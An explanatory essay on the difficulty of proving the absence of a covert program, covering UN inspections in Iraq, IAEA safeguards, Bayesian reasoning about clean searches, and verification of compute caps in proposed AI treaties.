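# Why an accused state cannot prove it has no covert weapons or AI program

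## What is a state accused of a secret program being asked to show?

Verification, in arms control, means checking whether states keep their promises about what they build and hold. Much of it happens at sites a state has declared, where inspectors count missiles or weigh uranium. It is harder to check for a *covert program*, meaning weapons or AI work that a state hides even though the rules forbid it or require the state to declare it. United Nations inspectors spent most of the years from 1991 to 2003 trying to establish whether Iraq still had one. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, routinely looks for hidden nuclear work in many countries. More recently, researchers have drafted agreements that would limit the size of the AI models anyone may train. Under such an agreement, one government could accuse another of secretly training a larger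 model.

A state falsely accused of running a secret program has to show that the program does not exist. Whether it can do so depends a good deal on what its accusers will accept as proof, which they seldom specify.

### One find against every place

Proving that a state has a hidden program takes very different evidence from proving that it has none. An inspector who opens a bunker and finds filled chemical shells has shown that a program exists, and can stop searching. Proving that there is no program would mean ruling out every building, every vehicle and every person who might be keeping quiet, and no list of searched sites can cover them all. Hans Blix, the Swedish diplomat who ran the UN inspections in Iraq from 2000 to 2003, asked how you can prove that there is no tennis ball in this room, or no anthrax in all of Iraq (IAEA Bulletin, 2004).

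His two questions are not equally hard. Someone could empty the room, lift the carpet and be almost sure whether the tennis ball was there. A country is much bigger than a room, a vial of anthrax is smaller than a tennis ball, and its owner can move it during the search. Blix (2003), in *Notes for Briefing the Security Council*, reported on 9 January that his teams had carried out 150 inspections at 127 sites and found no "smoking gun", but that this was no guarantee about other sites, underground stores or mobile units. A search's findings also become less reliable over time. In a speech published by the UN, the speaker said that the uncertainties about Iraq had grown every year since inspectors left in 1998.

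Finding something does not always prove that a state has a secret program. Blix's teams eventually made about 700 inspections and, at sites suggested by intelligence agencies, found something in only three cases: some nuclear documents, some missile boosters and several empty warheads for chemical weapons. According to the IAEA Bulletin, Blix thought it would take more inspections to learn whether these were part of a larger hidden program or remnants of one that no longer existed. A search that finds nothing is also some evidence that there is no program, and the evidence is stronger the more likely the search was to find one if it existed.

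### Declarations, and how to check them

Verification usually starts from a *declaration*, a state's formal statement of what it holds, where, and what it has done with it. Inspectors check the declaration for *correctness*, meaning that what the state declared is true, and *completeness*, meaning that it left nothing out. According to an IAEA lecture, inspectors check correctness so they can say that nobody has diverted the declared material, and completeness so they can say that there is no undeclared material.

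Suppose a café owner suspects the manager of taking coffee home. The manager writes down that there are twelve bags in the storeroom and none anywhere else. If the owner counts twelve bags and finds coffee in all of them, the statement about the storeroom is correct. The statement is complete only if there is no thirteenth bag anywhere else, such as the manager's garage, and the owner can't establish that by counting the bags in the storeroom.

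The owner can get part of the way there on paper. The café began the month with 10 bags, bought 30 and used 27, so 13 should be left. A sum of this kind is a *material balance*: everything made or imported must equal what the holder has used, destroyed, exported or still has. The IAEA (2022), in its *Safeguards Glossary*, writes it as an equation for "material unaccounted for":

beginning stock + increases − decreases − ending stock = 10 + 30 − 27 − 12 = 1 bag.

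For countable items, the difference between the records and the physical count should be zero, and any other result is a sign of a problem that inspectors should investigate. For bulk material, such as powders and liquids, the IAEA expects some difference because no scale is perfect and processing adds to the error. AI chips are countable, which is one reason to hope that they would be easier to account for than nerve agent.

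A balance that doesn't close shows a gap but not its cause. The missing bag may be in the garage, or a barista may have thrown out a split one and forgotten to write it down. A balance can also close when goods are hidden. If the manager bought a bag for cash and never entered it in the books, the totals still match. The method tests completeness only for goods that somebody recorded on the way in, and it works best when the records come from someone other than the suspect, such as the supplier's own invoices.

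### Certainty, an agreed standard, or a list of doubts

"Prove that you have no program" can mean at least three things, and a state's chances differ greatly between them.

An accused state may be asked to prove with certainty that it has no secret program, which no inspection system can do. The IAEA, which has been inspecting since 1962, accepts that absolute assurance is impossible and promises "credible assurances" instead. A state asked for certainty will fail whether or not it has a secret program, so its failure is not evidence of one.

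The state may be asked for proof to an agreed standard, where the parties settle beforehand which checks inspectors will make and what result will be good enough. The leading example is the *broader conclusion*, the IAEA's finding that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. The agency can draw it only for states that have accepted both full inspection of their nuclear material and the additional protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access. Its staff evaluate everything they know about the state and must find no indications of diversion of declared material, undeclared production at declared sites, or undeclared material or activity in the country as a whole. A lack of indications does not logically prove that all the material is in peaceful use, but states have agreed to let inspectors draw that conclusion after a certain amount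 of looking, so an honest state can pass.

An accused state can also be asked to resolve particular doubts. In Resolution 1284, adopted in 1999, the UN Security Council referred to Iraq's "unresolved disarmament issues" and "key remaining disarmament tasks". Such a list helps the accused state because it is finite and the state can tell what evidence would settle each item, such as an import record or the missing shells. But the list covers only what somebody thought to ask, and it may include questions the state can no longer answer because the records are gone.

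Much of the dispute over Iraq in the winter of 2002–03 came from answering one of these demands with evidence suited to another. Iraqi officials cited the access they had given inspectors, and the searches that found nothing, as confirmation that they had no banned weapons. Blix told the Council that prompt access was indispensable but "by no means sufficient" in a large country that had avoided disclosure before. The inspectors had a list of specific doubts, and he thought resubmitting old documents would not remove them. Even perfect answers to the list would not have satisfied anyone who wanted certainty.

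### Who has to prove it

The *burden of proof* is the duty to produce evidence, together with the risk of losing if there isn't enough. Who carries the burden hardly matters when evidence is plentiful, but evidence about hidden programs is nearly always thin, so the burden usually decides the outcome.

In a criminal trial the accuser bears the burden of proof, but the UN Security Council's inspectors placed it on Iraq. As they arrived in Baghdad in November 2002, their chief, Hans Blix, told the Council that they would assume Iraq had banned weapons unless it could prove otherwise, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article *Iraq Bears Burden of Proof*. Even if Iraq had nothing to declare, it would have to support its word with documents or testimony. Blix told PBS, the American public broadcaster, that it was not for his teams "to run around in every house in Iraq". In January 2003 he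 said that a person accused of illegally possessing weapons may go free for lack of evidence, but a state that has used such weapons must present solid evidence that it no longer has any, or hand over what remains.

Beyond Iraq's bad record, a good argument for this arrangement is that the state knows what it did and has most of the evidence in its own files. A cooperative ministry could supply more in a week than an inspector might learn in years of searching. The evidence Blix listed included budgets, letters of credit, production and destruction records, transport notes, and interviews free of intimidation. He also asked for the names of everyone who had worked on the old programs, because showing that they had moved to permitted jobs would lend some support to the claim that the programs had stopped.

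On the other hand, an innocent state may be unable to meet this burden. It may have kept poor records, or destroyed them. If it never had a program, it has no destruction certificates to offer, and Blix's reason for reversing the rule, past use, does not apply to it. A sensible division of the burden might require the accuser to say exactly what it doubts and the state to produce whatever records an honest government would normally have on that point. That still leaves the question of what follows when the records do not exist. Blix held that inspectors could not close a file merely because nobody can prove a negative, and that they had to report that the absence of the item was "not assured". That phrase means only that the state has not met its burden, which does not establish that it has the item.

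### What the accusation would look like for AI

Training an AI model means repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs fit a body of data, which takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. A *FLOP*, short for floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and engineers measure the size of a training run by the total number of FLOP it took. (FLOP per second instead measures how fast a machine works.) A *compute cap* is an agreed limit on the computation used to train a model.

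The proposals disagree on where the limit should be. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of them, and four give a size above which runs would be banned. One sets it at 10^24 FLOP, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27. Three of the four also set a lower threshold, at 10^22 or 10^25, above which a run would need a licence or monitoring.

The drafters favor computation because it can be inspected. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* notes that data and algorithms are easy to copy, whereas large-scale computing needs physical chips, usually housed together in big data centres whose capacity others can measure. A *training cluster* is a set of AI chips linked so that they can train one model together. Because chips differ in speed, cluster size is usually measured in *H100-equivalents*, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. *An International Agreement to Prevent the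 Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, defines the unit as 989 trillion FLOP per second and would regulate any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents.

Anyone can use that figure to calculate how long a hidden cluster would take to exceed a given cap. The times below assume that every chip runs continuously at its full rated speed. Real clusters don't achieve this, so they would take longer.

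| Cluster (H100-equivalents) | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 20 years | 2,000 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 4 months | 32 years |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 28 hours | 4 months |

The choice of cap therefore decides what an accused state has to show. Under a cap of 10^27, it must show that it has no secret installation of many thousands of chips. Under a cap of 10^24, it must show that it has no secret roomful of chips, which is the same kind of problem as showing that it has no anthrax. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that 100 high-end gaming cards, which anyone can buy, have the computing power of about 33 H100s. It gives no precise size at which a cluster begins to matter, because a slightly smaller one can typically do the same work in slightly more time. The question may also extend beyond the state's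 own territory, since developers can rent data-centre capacity in other jurisdictions, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board warns.

### Why accusers are in a hurry

*Breakout time* is how long a state would need, after deciding to break the rules, to reach what the rules exist to prevent. For nuclear weapons, people usually mean the time to get enough material for one bomb. The IAEA plans around a narrower measure, conversion time, which is the time needed to turn nuclear material into the metal parts of a weapon if all the necessary plants already exist and work. Its estimates range from 7–10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium already in metal form to 3–12 months for low-enriched uranium. Inspectors have to check material more often when its conversion time is shorter.

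An accuser with a year to decide can let inspectors follow up an odd reading, request files and return. If the accuser has only ten days, the answers may come too late, and it may be tempted to treat an open question as a sign of guilt. Baker (2023) argues in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that when states do not trust verification to be quick and reliable, cheating becomes less risky, others become less likely to stop it, and states gain a reason to break the agreement before a rival does. This argument assumes that states can tell when verification is weak and that each would rather cheat than be the only one to comply. Where that holds, an innocent state's inability to clear itself can push its rivals to cheat.

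For AI, the table covers only the training run, which is one part of the breakout time. How long it would take to turn a finished model into a decisive advantage over other states is guesswork, and it might never happen. Someone who thinks it would take a few weeks will want near certainty before trusting a rival, while someone who thinks it would take several years can accept an agreed standard and the occasional unanswered question.

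### Two kinds of absence

On 5 June, after the invasion of Iraq, Blix (2003) gave what he expected to be his last report, *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council*. His inspectors had never found evidence that Iraq had continued or resumed its programs for weapons of mass destruction, apart from one type of missile they had judged to be banned. Yet the long list of unaccounted-for items was no shorter. Iraq said it had destroyed a great deal in 1991 without inspectors present, and Brigadier General Alaa Saeed, one of its senior weapons scientists, told the *Los Angeles Times* (2003) that many of the records were gone, along with the chemical agents.

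There was no trace of a program, nor any evidence that it had been ended. An empty search counts slightly in a state's favour, but a missing record of destruction counts against it, because the weapons are known to have existed. The same innocent history can produce both. Blix told the Council that the lack of finds could mean that Iraq had destroyed the items or that it had hidden them well, and he thought it unjustified to conclude that something existed merely because it was unaccounted for. A state that never had a program needs only to explain why nobody can find one, but a state that quietly gave one up must also account for everything the program once held. For AI, that could mean several thousand chips, sold or scrapped without witnesses.

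## When does finding nothing count as evidence that nothing is there?

In June 2002 Donald Rumsfeld, then US defense secretary, told reporters at NATO headquarters that "the absence of evidence is not the evidence of absence". Archaeologists, criminologists and statisticians also use the saying. If it is literally true, a search that finds nothing can never count in favour of a state falsely accused of a covert program, so the state gains nothing by letting inspectors in.

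The philosopher Christopher Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, argues that the saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is false whenever somebody has looked properly. If he looks and finds no bear tracks in the snow around his cabin, that is evidence that no bear has visited. It is not evidence if he never went outside to check, or if he shares the cabin with a friend who always covers up bear tracks, because then he would see no tracks whether or not a bear had come.

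Stephens takes Rumsfeld to be commenting on the failure of UN inspectors to find weapons in Iraq. But in June 2002, when Rumsfeld made the remark, nobody was searching on the ground. The inspectors had left in 1998 and did not return until November 2002. Intelligence agencies were watching from outside, with an unknown chance of seeing anything. The remark was therefore much easier to defend than it would have been by the following spring, after hundreds of inspections.

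### What a clean search is worth

Suppose a government thinks there is a 30% chance that a rival state has a hidden training cluster. This starting figure is its *prior*. Inspectors make a search that would find the cluster half the time if it existed, so the *detection probability* is 50%, and they find nothing. (The figures are only illustrative, and how well anyone can detect a real data centre is a matter for measurement.)

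Now picture 100 states under the same suspicion, 30 of them guilty and 70 innocent. The search catches 15 of the guilty ones. That leaves 85 states with a clean result, of which 15 are guilty, so the probability of guilt after a clean search is 15 out of 85, or 17.6%. This new figure is the *posterior*. Bayes' rule, the theorem that turns a prior into a posterior, gives the same answer in symbols. With prior p and detection probability d:

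probability of guilt after a clean search = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd) = (0.3 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.15) = 17.6%

Veterinary scientists use this calculation to judge whether a country is free of an animal disease. *Combining information from surveys of several species* uses the same formula, with different letters, to estimate the chance that Sweden, Finland and mainland Norway are free of a tapeworm.

Odds make a series of searches easier to follow. The odds of guilt start at 30 to 70. The *likelihood ratio* of an observation is its probability if the state is guilty divided by its probability if the state is innocent. A guilty state passes the search half the time, and an innocent one always passes, assuming inspectors don't mistake something harmless for a cluster, so a clean result has a ratio of 0.5. Multiplying the old odds by this ratio gives the new odds, 15 to 70. A clean search therefore reduces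 the odds by a fraction equal to its detection probability. For example, a search that would succeed a tenth of the time reduces them by a tenth. If searches like this one are independent, meaning that one miss makes the next no more likely, the probability of guilt is 5.1% after three clean searches and 1.3% after five, but it never reaches zero.

Before searching, the accuser expects a 15% chance of a find, which would raise the probability of guilt to 100%, and an 85% chance of a clean result, which would lower it to 17.6%. Weighted by their chances, these average 30%, the accuser's starting estimate. If a find would raise suspicion, a clean search has to lower it. In *Objective Evidence and Absence* (2008), the philosopher Michael Strevens calls this the "risk principle": a test that could support a hypothesis must also be able to count against it. An accuser that demands a search and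 would treat a find as proof can't then dismiss a clean result as meaningless.

### Why statisticians repeat the saying anyway

The statisticians' complaint is about searches that were unlikely to find anything. In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, a one-page note for doctors, Altman and Bland (1995) objected to calling a clinical trial "negative" when the difference between two treatments was not statistically significant at the conventional 5% level. The word suggests that the treatments are equally good, but often the trial had too few patients to tell. They cited a review of 71 such trials from 1978–79, of which only 30% were large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting even a 50% difference between treatments.

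Their worst example compared two treatments for bleeding veins. The researchers calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled 100. That gave the trial a 5% chance of a significant result if the difference they cared about was real. By the usual convention, two equally good treatments would also produce a significant result about 5% of the time by chance. A negative result was therefore about as likely if the treatments differed by that much as if they were equal. Its likelihood ratio was close to 1, so it provided almost no evidence either way. The researchers nevertheless concluded that the treatments were equally effective.

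Suppose an accuser thinks there is a 30% chance that a state has a covert weapons program. If a search with a 5% chance of detecting the program and no false alarms finds nothing, the accuser's estimate should fall only to 28.9%. Several weak searches can provide stronger evidence if their results are combined. Altman and Bland describe 24 trials of drugs that dissolve blood clots after a heart attack. Only five gave a significant result, but together the trials showed that the drugs cut deaths by 22%. Similarly, 14 independent searches with a 5% chance of detection each have about a 50% chance of detecting a program between them.

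None of this contradicts Bayes' rule. Altman and Bland objected to people who report finding nothing without reporting how likely they were to find something that was there. The same objection applies to Iraqi officials who cited clean inspections as confirmation, and to any government that counts visits without estimating what they could have found.

Strevens recounts how the philosopher Elliott Sober came to a similar view by considering fossils. If two species share an ancestor, forms intermediate between them are more likely to have existed, so a fossil of one would support shared ancestry. By the risk principle, an expedition that looks for such a fossil and finds none has produced evidence against shared ancestry. Sober accepted this and concluded that the saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" could not be literally true. He read it charitably as a claim that absence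 of evidence is usually very weak evidence of absence.

Strevens thinks this makes the people in the T-shirts look a little disingenuous, and instead interprets the slogan to mean that absence of evidence is not *objective* evidence of absence. If someone finds the fossil, everyone agrees that the creature existed. If nobody finds it, how strongly this counts against the creature's existence depends on the chance of missing a fossil that was there. That chance depends on where the creature lived, how often its remains were preserved and where the expedition dug, and experts disagree on all of these. They can agree that the failed dig is evidence against the creature's existence and still have no way to choose between "it never existed" and "we haven't looked hard enough". Strevens admits that the doctrine may go too far.

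His reading fits the dispute over covert programs better than Sober's does. If inspectors open a warehouse and find the cluster, nobody needs to know how likely they were to open that warehouse. If they find nothing, how far suspicion should fall depends on the detection probability, and each side has a motive to bias the estimate in its favor. After one failed search, an accuser that puts the probability at 5% is left with 28.9% suspicion, while an accused state that puts it at 95% thinks suspicion should have fallen to 2.1%. The parties can narrow this gap by hiding targets of their own and counting how many the inspectors find, which palaeontologists can't do.

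### A program that no search would find

The fall to 1.3% after five searches assumes that the searches could have found any program the state might be running. Some programs may be beyond the reach of every search because they are deep underground, on a military base that the agreement exempts, or on rented machines in another country. Suppose this is true of a fifth of possible programs. Of the 100 suspected states, 70 are innocent, 24 have a program that searches can find and 6 have one that they can't. Each round of searches catches half of the states that remain from the 24 and none of the 6. However many searches a state passes, the probability that it has a program never falls below 6 in 76, or about 7.9%.

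| Clean searches | Guilt, if searches can find any program | Guilt, if a fifth of programs are out of reach | Chance of a program that is out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 6.0% |
| 1 | 17.6% | 20.5% | 6.8% |
| 3 | 5.1% | 11.4% | 7.6% |
| 5 | 1.3% | 8.8% | 7.8% |
| 10 | 0.04% | 7.9% | 7.9% |

As clean searches reduce the total suspicion, the chance of a well-hidden program rises from 6% towards 7.9%. Such a program accounts for a fifth of the suspicion at the start, a third after one clean search and 89% after five. An accuser that believed in a well-hidden program all along is right that each clean search makes one more likely. Its mistake is to overlook that innocence becomes more likely by the same factor, rising from 70% towards 92.1%. The ratio between the two stays at 6 to 70 however many searches there are, because searches of this kind can't distinguish a perfectly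 hidden program from no program at all.

A worse mistake is to change the assumption after the fact. If the accuser decides, after five clean searches, that the program must be of a kind no search could find, it has raised the out-of-reach share from 20% to 100%. The searches then provide no evidence, and suspicion returns to 30%. Similarly, it is fair to allow for Stephens's friend in the cabin, who covers the tracks, if there was already reason to think he was staying there, but not to assume he is there just because the snow is clean.

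Even an honest accuser may give too little weight to searches that find nothing. *Belief formation and the persistence of biased beliefs* (2023) offers a theoretical model in which people have limited capacity to process information and so tend to discard weak evidence. When the evidence for a belief is strong but rare, and the evidence against it is weak but frequent, they retain mostly the evidence in favour. Weapons searches fit that description, since a find is rare and decisive, while each clean visit means little alone. The model shows how the bias could arise, but it doesn't establish that any government has had it.

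The study *Serosurveillance and participatory disease surveillance of Peste des Petits Ruminants* calculated the probability that Georgia and Armenia were free of a viral disease of sheep and goats in 2019 and 2020. The researchers had not sampled every district, so they left out the unsampled ones and stated that the results held only for the areas sampled. Weapons inspectors could likewise give one figure for the places they can reach and a separate estimate for the places they cannot.

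A gap in coverage can also be a hidden fault shared by a series of tests. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) analysed this problem in *Too good to be true*, using a police line-up as one example. They assumed that a witness picks a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13%, and that guilt and innocence start out equally likely. They also assumed that one line-up in a hundred is biased, so that witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time whether or not he is guilty. With that 1% fault, no number of unanimous witnesses brings the probability of guilt to 95%. After a few witnesses, further agreement lowers the probability, because unanimity becomes more likely to be the result of bias.

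Suspicion levels off after many clean searches instead of climbing back, because an innocent state passes every one. A fault shared by all the searches still determines where it levels off. If there is a 20% chance that an official in the inspectorate would warn a guilty state before every visit, the calculation is the same as for the unreachable fifth, and suspicion again can't fall below 7.9%, however many times the inspectors repeat the same kind of visit. To lower it further, they need a method that fails for different reasons, such as checking the chip maker's sales ledger, which a tip-off about visits wouldn't change.

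### Missing records

How much a missing record counts against a state depends on whether an innocent state would have had it to show.

Suppose again that the state is 30% likely to be guilty before any searches, and that a guilty state would have no genuine records to offer. If an innocent state would also lack records 80% of the time, the likelihood ratio of their absence is 1 / 0.8 = 1.25, and suspicion rises only from 30% to 35%. If an innocent state would be expected to keep the records and would lack them only 5% of the time, the ratio is 1 / 0.05 = 20, and suspicion rises to 90%. When Iraq reported that many of its 1991 records were gone, how suspicious their absence was depended largely on whether an innocent Iraq would have kept them.

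Clean searches may not be able to offset missing records. If searches cannot detect a fifth of programs, even an endless run of clean ones only divides the odds of guilt by five, while the absence of mandatory records multiplies those odds by 20. A state that starts with a 30% probability of guilt, lacks the records it was bound to keep, and then passes every search has a 63% probability of guilt. This calculation assumes that the two kinds of evidence are independent. The result would also change if outsiders had witnessed a fire that destroyed the archive, because the fire would give an innocent reason for the missing records and bring the factor of 20 back towards 1.

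A guilty state may also forge its papers. Suppose half of guilty states would produce a convincing set. If 80% of honest states keep no records, missing papers are 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 times as likely from a guilty state as from an honest one, which lowers a 30% probability of guilt to 21%. If 95% of honest states keep records, a guilty state is 0.5 / 0.95 = 0.53 times as likely as an honest one to produce them, so producing them is worth about as much as one clean search with a 50% chance of detection. Documents therefore help an innocent state mainly to the extent that a guilty one would struggle to fake them.

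### How much doubt an accuser will accept

Whether 7.9% is low enough depends on what the accuser stands to lose. It can make two mistakes. It can act against an innocent state, by imposing sanctions, say, or leaving the agreement or bombing a building, at a cost of C_false. Or it can leave a guilty state alone, at a cost of C_missed. If p is the probability of guilt, acting has the lower expected cost when p × C_missed is greater than (1 − p) × C_false, which rearranges to:

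act if p > C_false / (C_false + C_missed)

If missing a real program would be 20 times as bad as punishing an innocent state, the threshold is 1/21, or 4.8%.

The same reasoning applies in medicine and banking. According to *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20% is treating a missed cancer as four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. Elkan (2001) notes in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that it can be rational to refuse a large credit card payment even when it is most likely legitimate.

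In the example, the accuser wants to act if its suspicion is above 4.8%, but clean searches can't lower that suspicion below 7.9%. If searches could find any program, four clean ones would have been enough to satisfy this accuser. Because a fifth of programs are out of reach, it will still want to act after a thousand clean searches. The state's best response is to open places that were previously closed, since repeating the same visits won't satisfy the accuser. If it cuts the out-of-reach share from 20% to under about 12%, enough clean searches will take suspicion below 4.8%.

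In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) reach a related result using a model of how wars start. When other states can see perfectly whether a state is arming, the threat of preventive war deters it from doing so and peace prevails. When arming can go undetected, a state may be tempted to arm secretly and present its new weapons as an accomplished fact. Its adversaries know this, so they may strike without conclusive evidence.

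However, the simple threshold assumes that acting would prevent all the harm from a real program. After many clean searches, most of the remaining suspicion concerns a program whose location nobody knows, and a military strike is of little use without a location. If acting would prevent only a quarter of the harm, the threshold rises from 4.8% to 1 in 6, or 16.7%, and the same accuser should not strike. This argument is weaker against sanctions, which can be imposed without knowing where the program is.

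### Disputed priors and ageing searches

The 30% prior was arbitrary, and real priors are seldom much better founded. Friedman observes in *War and Chance* that the most important judgments in international politics also tend to be the most subjective, and that officials overestimated the chance that Saddam Hussein was pursuing weapons of mass destruction in 2003. With the same 20-to-1 stakes and the same unreachable fifth, an accuser that starts at 10% is satisfied after two clean searches, while one that starts at 50% can never get below 16.7%, however many searches come back clean. Stephens is right that a clean search lowers suspicion from any starting point except certainty, but the two governments will still do opposite things, even though both have reasoned correctly from the same inspections.

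The chance of detection also depends on how much is hidden. In *An evaluation of the sensitivity of acute flaccid paralysis surveillance*, Watkins, Martin and colleagues (2009) estimated how well Australia's reporting of childhood paralysis would reveal polio. If one person in 100,000 were infected, about 199 people nationally, the system had an 8.2% chance of detecting it each month. At one in a million, about 20 people, the chance was 0.9%. Starting from a 50% probability that Australia was free of polio, five years without a detected case raised that probability to 96.9% for the higher level of infection, but only to 56.5% for the lower one. Similarly, finding nothing does less to clear a state accused of hiding a few hundred chips than one accused of hiding a hundred thousand, even if the inspectors work just as hard.

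Old searches also lose value, because an innocent state can later start a program. Watkins and colleagues discounted each month's result for the chance that a traveller had since brought the virus in. Without that discount, five years of clean results at 8.2% a month would have given about 99.4%. In the weapons example, suppose an innocent state has a 2% chance of starting a program in any year, and inspectors make one search a year at 50%. Even if nothing is beyond the inspectors' reach, suspicion settles at about 2% right after each clean search and rises to about 4% by the next.

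Animal-health authorities have dealt with much of this by agreeing on conventions. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024) explains that certainty would take a perfect test of every animal. Instead, authorities choose a "design prevalence", the lowest level of infection that surveillance must be able to detect, and decide how confident they need to be of detecting it. For classical scrapie, a brain disease of sheep and goats, the EU no longer uses the word "free". Its rules now recognise countries with a "negligible risk", according to the *Evaluation of the application of Slovenia* for that status. Weapons inspectors could adopt the same conventions, but they would have a harder time estimating the detection probability, because a government with something to hide, unlike an infection,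 will study the surveillance plan and look for gaps.

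## Why could Iraq not account for the weapons it had destroyed?

Iraq's obligation to account for its weapons dates from the end of the 1991 Gulf War, in which a US-led coalition drove its army out of Kuwait. On 3 April 1991 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 687, which required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and every ballistic missile with a range above 150 kilometres. The IAEA handled nuclear matters, and the Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to handle the rest. According to UNSCOM's summary of its work in *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999), Iraq would first disclose everything, UNSCOM would then verify the disclosure, and Iraq would finally destroy the weapons or give them up under international supervision.

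An inspector who counts a stack of shells and then watches a crew burn them knows how many were destroyed. If the crew burns them before the count, the inspector's only evidence is the ash and the owner's word.

UNMOVIC's *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006) lists the inspection rights Iraq accepted in May 1991, including visits without notice to any location, copies of any record, interviews, aerial photographs and samples of any kind. But inspectors could not use these rights to determine what Iraq had destroyed that summer before anyone counted it.

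### The destruction nobody watched

Iraqi officials later said they had kept part of the arsenal for about two months after Resolution 687 because they thought the country's existence was under threat. UNMOVIC, the commission led by Hans Blix that replaced UNSCOM in 1999, gives their account of what followed in its working paper *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003). In early July 1991 Lieutenant-General Hussein Kamal, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of the weapons industries, ordered his staff to destroy what they had kept. They did so in secret, and Iraq admitted it only in March 1992. This *unilateral destruction*, carried out without inspectors present, broke the resolution.

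According to *Amb. Richard Butler's Presentation to the UN Security Council* (Butler, 1998), given while he was head of UNSCOM, Iraq presented 48 operational long-range missiles to the inspectors and kept 85. It presented 38,000 chemical munitions, some of them empty, and kept 46,000. It kept all of its biological weapons and declared none.

Iraqi crews blew up missiles and warheads and buried the pieces in the desert. They melted other parts in foundries and threw gyroscope components into rivers and canals. In a letter to the Security Council of 17 November 1997, Iraq said that it had kept no written or visual records because "it was not foreseen that Iraq needed to prove the destruction to anybody". This is plausible up to a point, since officials hiding weapons from inspectors have little reason to document how they got rid of them. But the letter overstated the case, because two years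 earlier Iraq had given UNSCOM an inventory of the missiles it had destroyed. Inspectors also knew of two diaries covering the period when Iraq destroyed its missile fuel, which Iraq said it did not have. UNSCOM complained that Iraq had often said a document did not exist, and that Iraq had later produced it or inspectors had found it.

Iraq also interfered with the remains. Butler told the Council that Iraq had scattered pieces of ordinary warheads at sites where it claimed to have destroyed "special" warheads, the kind built to carry chemical or biological agents. At Al Alam, near Tikrit, Iraq said it had blown up and buried about 100 tonnes of missile parts, but inspectors could account for 12 tonnes. Iraq then said it had secretly dug parts up again in 1992 and melted them. Inspectors looked for the ingots from this and other meltings, expecting about 200 tonnes of metal, and verified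 50. Iraq then said some of the material had gone into rivers and canals, a claim UNSCOM could not check.

Aerial photographs contradicted some of the dates Iraq gave. Iraq said it destroyed 15 special warheads at Nibai on 9 July 1991, but a photograph from that day shows no warheads or activity at the site. It also said it destroyed missile launchers at Bismayah in July, but changed the date to October after photographs showed no activity there.

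A false destruction date does not mean that the weapon survived. In August 1997 inspectors identified remains of the chassis and launching arms of all ten imported combat launchers. Iraq had destroyed them but lied about when, and had probably kept them some months longer than it admitted. UNSCOM could establish this because the launchers were large vehicles, the supplier had confirmed how many it sold, and someone had photographed the site.

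### A balance that nearly closed

UNSCOM called the material balance the cornerstone of its work. Its best result was for the Scud-type missiles that Iraq had imported.

| What happened to the missiles | Iraq's figure | What supported it |
|---|---|---|
| Used before 1980, for example in training | 8 | Iraqi documents |
| Fired in the war with Iran, 1980–88 | 516 | Iraqi documents, with independent sources for some |
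| Used in tests and experiments, 1985–90 | 69 | Iraqi documents, with independent sources for some |
| Fired in the Gulf War, 1991 | 93 | Iraqi documents, with independent sources for nearly all |
| Destroyed under supervision, July 1991 | 48 | Inspectors watched |
| Destroyed in secret, July and October 1991 | 85 | Iraqi documents, and engine remains from 83 |
| Total | 819 | The supplier's delivery data |

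In November 1997 UNSCOM's members said they were satisfied that they had accounted for 817 of the 819 missiles. They could do this because the supplier had handed over its delivery figures and the engines' serial numbers, so they did not have to rely on Iraq's word for the total.

In March 2003 UNMOVIC reopened even this balance by questioning 14 missiles that Iraq said it had used as targets in a project to develop missile interception. Some documents supported the claim, but UNMOVIC doubted that Iraq would have used valuable weapons that way and wrote that it could not rule out that Iraq had kept some missiles.

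No foreign supplier could confirm how many weapons Iraq had built itself. The 1991 inventory listed seven Iraqi-made missiles, but inspectors found no trace of them, though they had found thousands of pieces of the imported missiles. Iraq first said the seven were training missiles that it had destroyed with the others, and later said it had secretly removed their remains. Some 50 conventional warheads, about half imported and half Iraqi-made, were also missing from the debris.

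UNSCOM warned that its tables often relied on unverified totals declared by Iraq. The tables would therefore miss any production run that Iraq had left out. UNSCOM did not attempt a balance for biological weapons because it had no firm figure for either side of the balance.

### Mustard gas and the 6,526 bombs

Sulphur mustard is an oily liquid that blisters the skin and damages the lungs. It made up about 70% of Iraq's chemical arsenal, and Iraq's declared figures, in tonnes, almost balance:

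2,850 produced − 2,070 used − 100 discarded − 596 destroyed under supervision = 84

The inspectors could identify what made up the remaining 80 tonnes or so. Iraq said it had lost 550 filled artillery shells shortly after the Gulf War and that a fire had destroyed 450 filled aerial bombs. The shells held only a couple of tonnes in total, while the bombs held about 70.

Nobody could check Iraq's claim that it had used 2,070 tonnes of chemical agent between 1983 and 1988, mostly against Iran. In July 1998 UNSCOM inspectors found a document listing how many chemical munitions Iraq had used in the war with Iran, but Iraqi officials took it back from the chief inspector. Iraq gave it to UNMOVIC more than four years later, and it showed that the air force had dropped 6,526 fewer chemical bombs than Iraq had declared. Those bombs would have held about 1,000 tonnes of agent, most of it mustard, so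 the amount of mustard unaccounted for would grow roughly tenfold.

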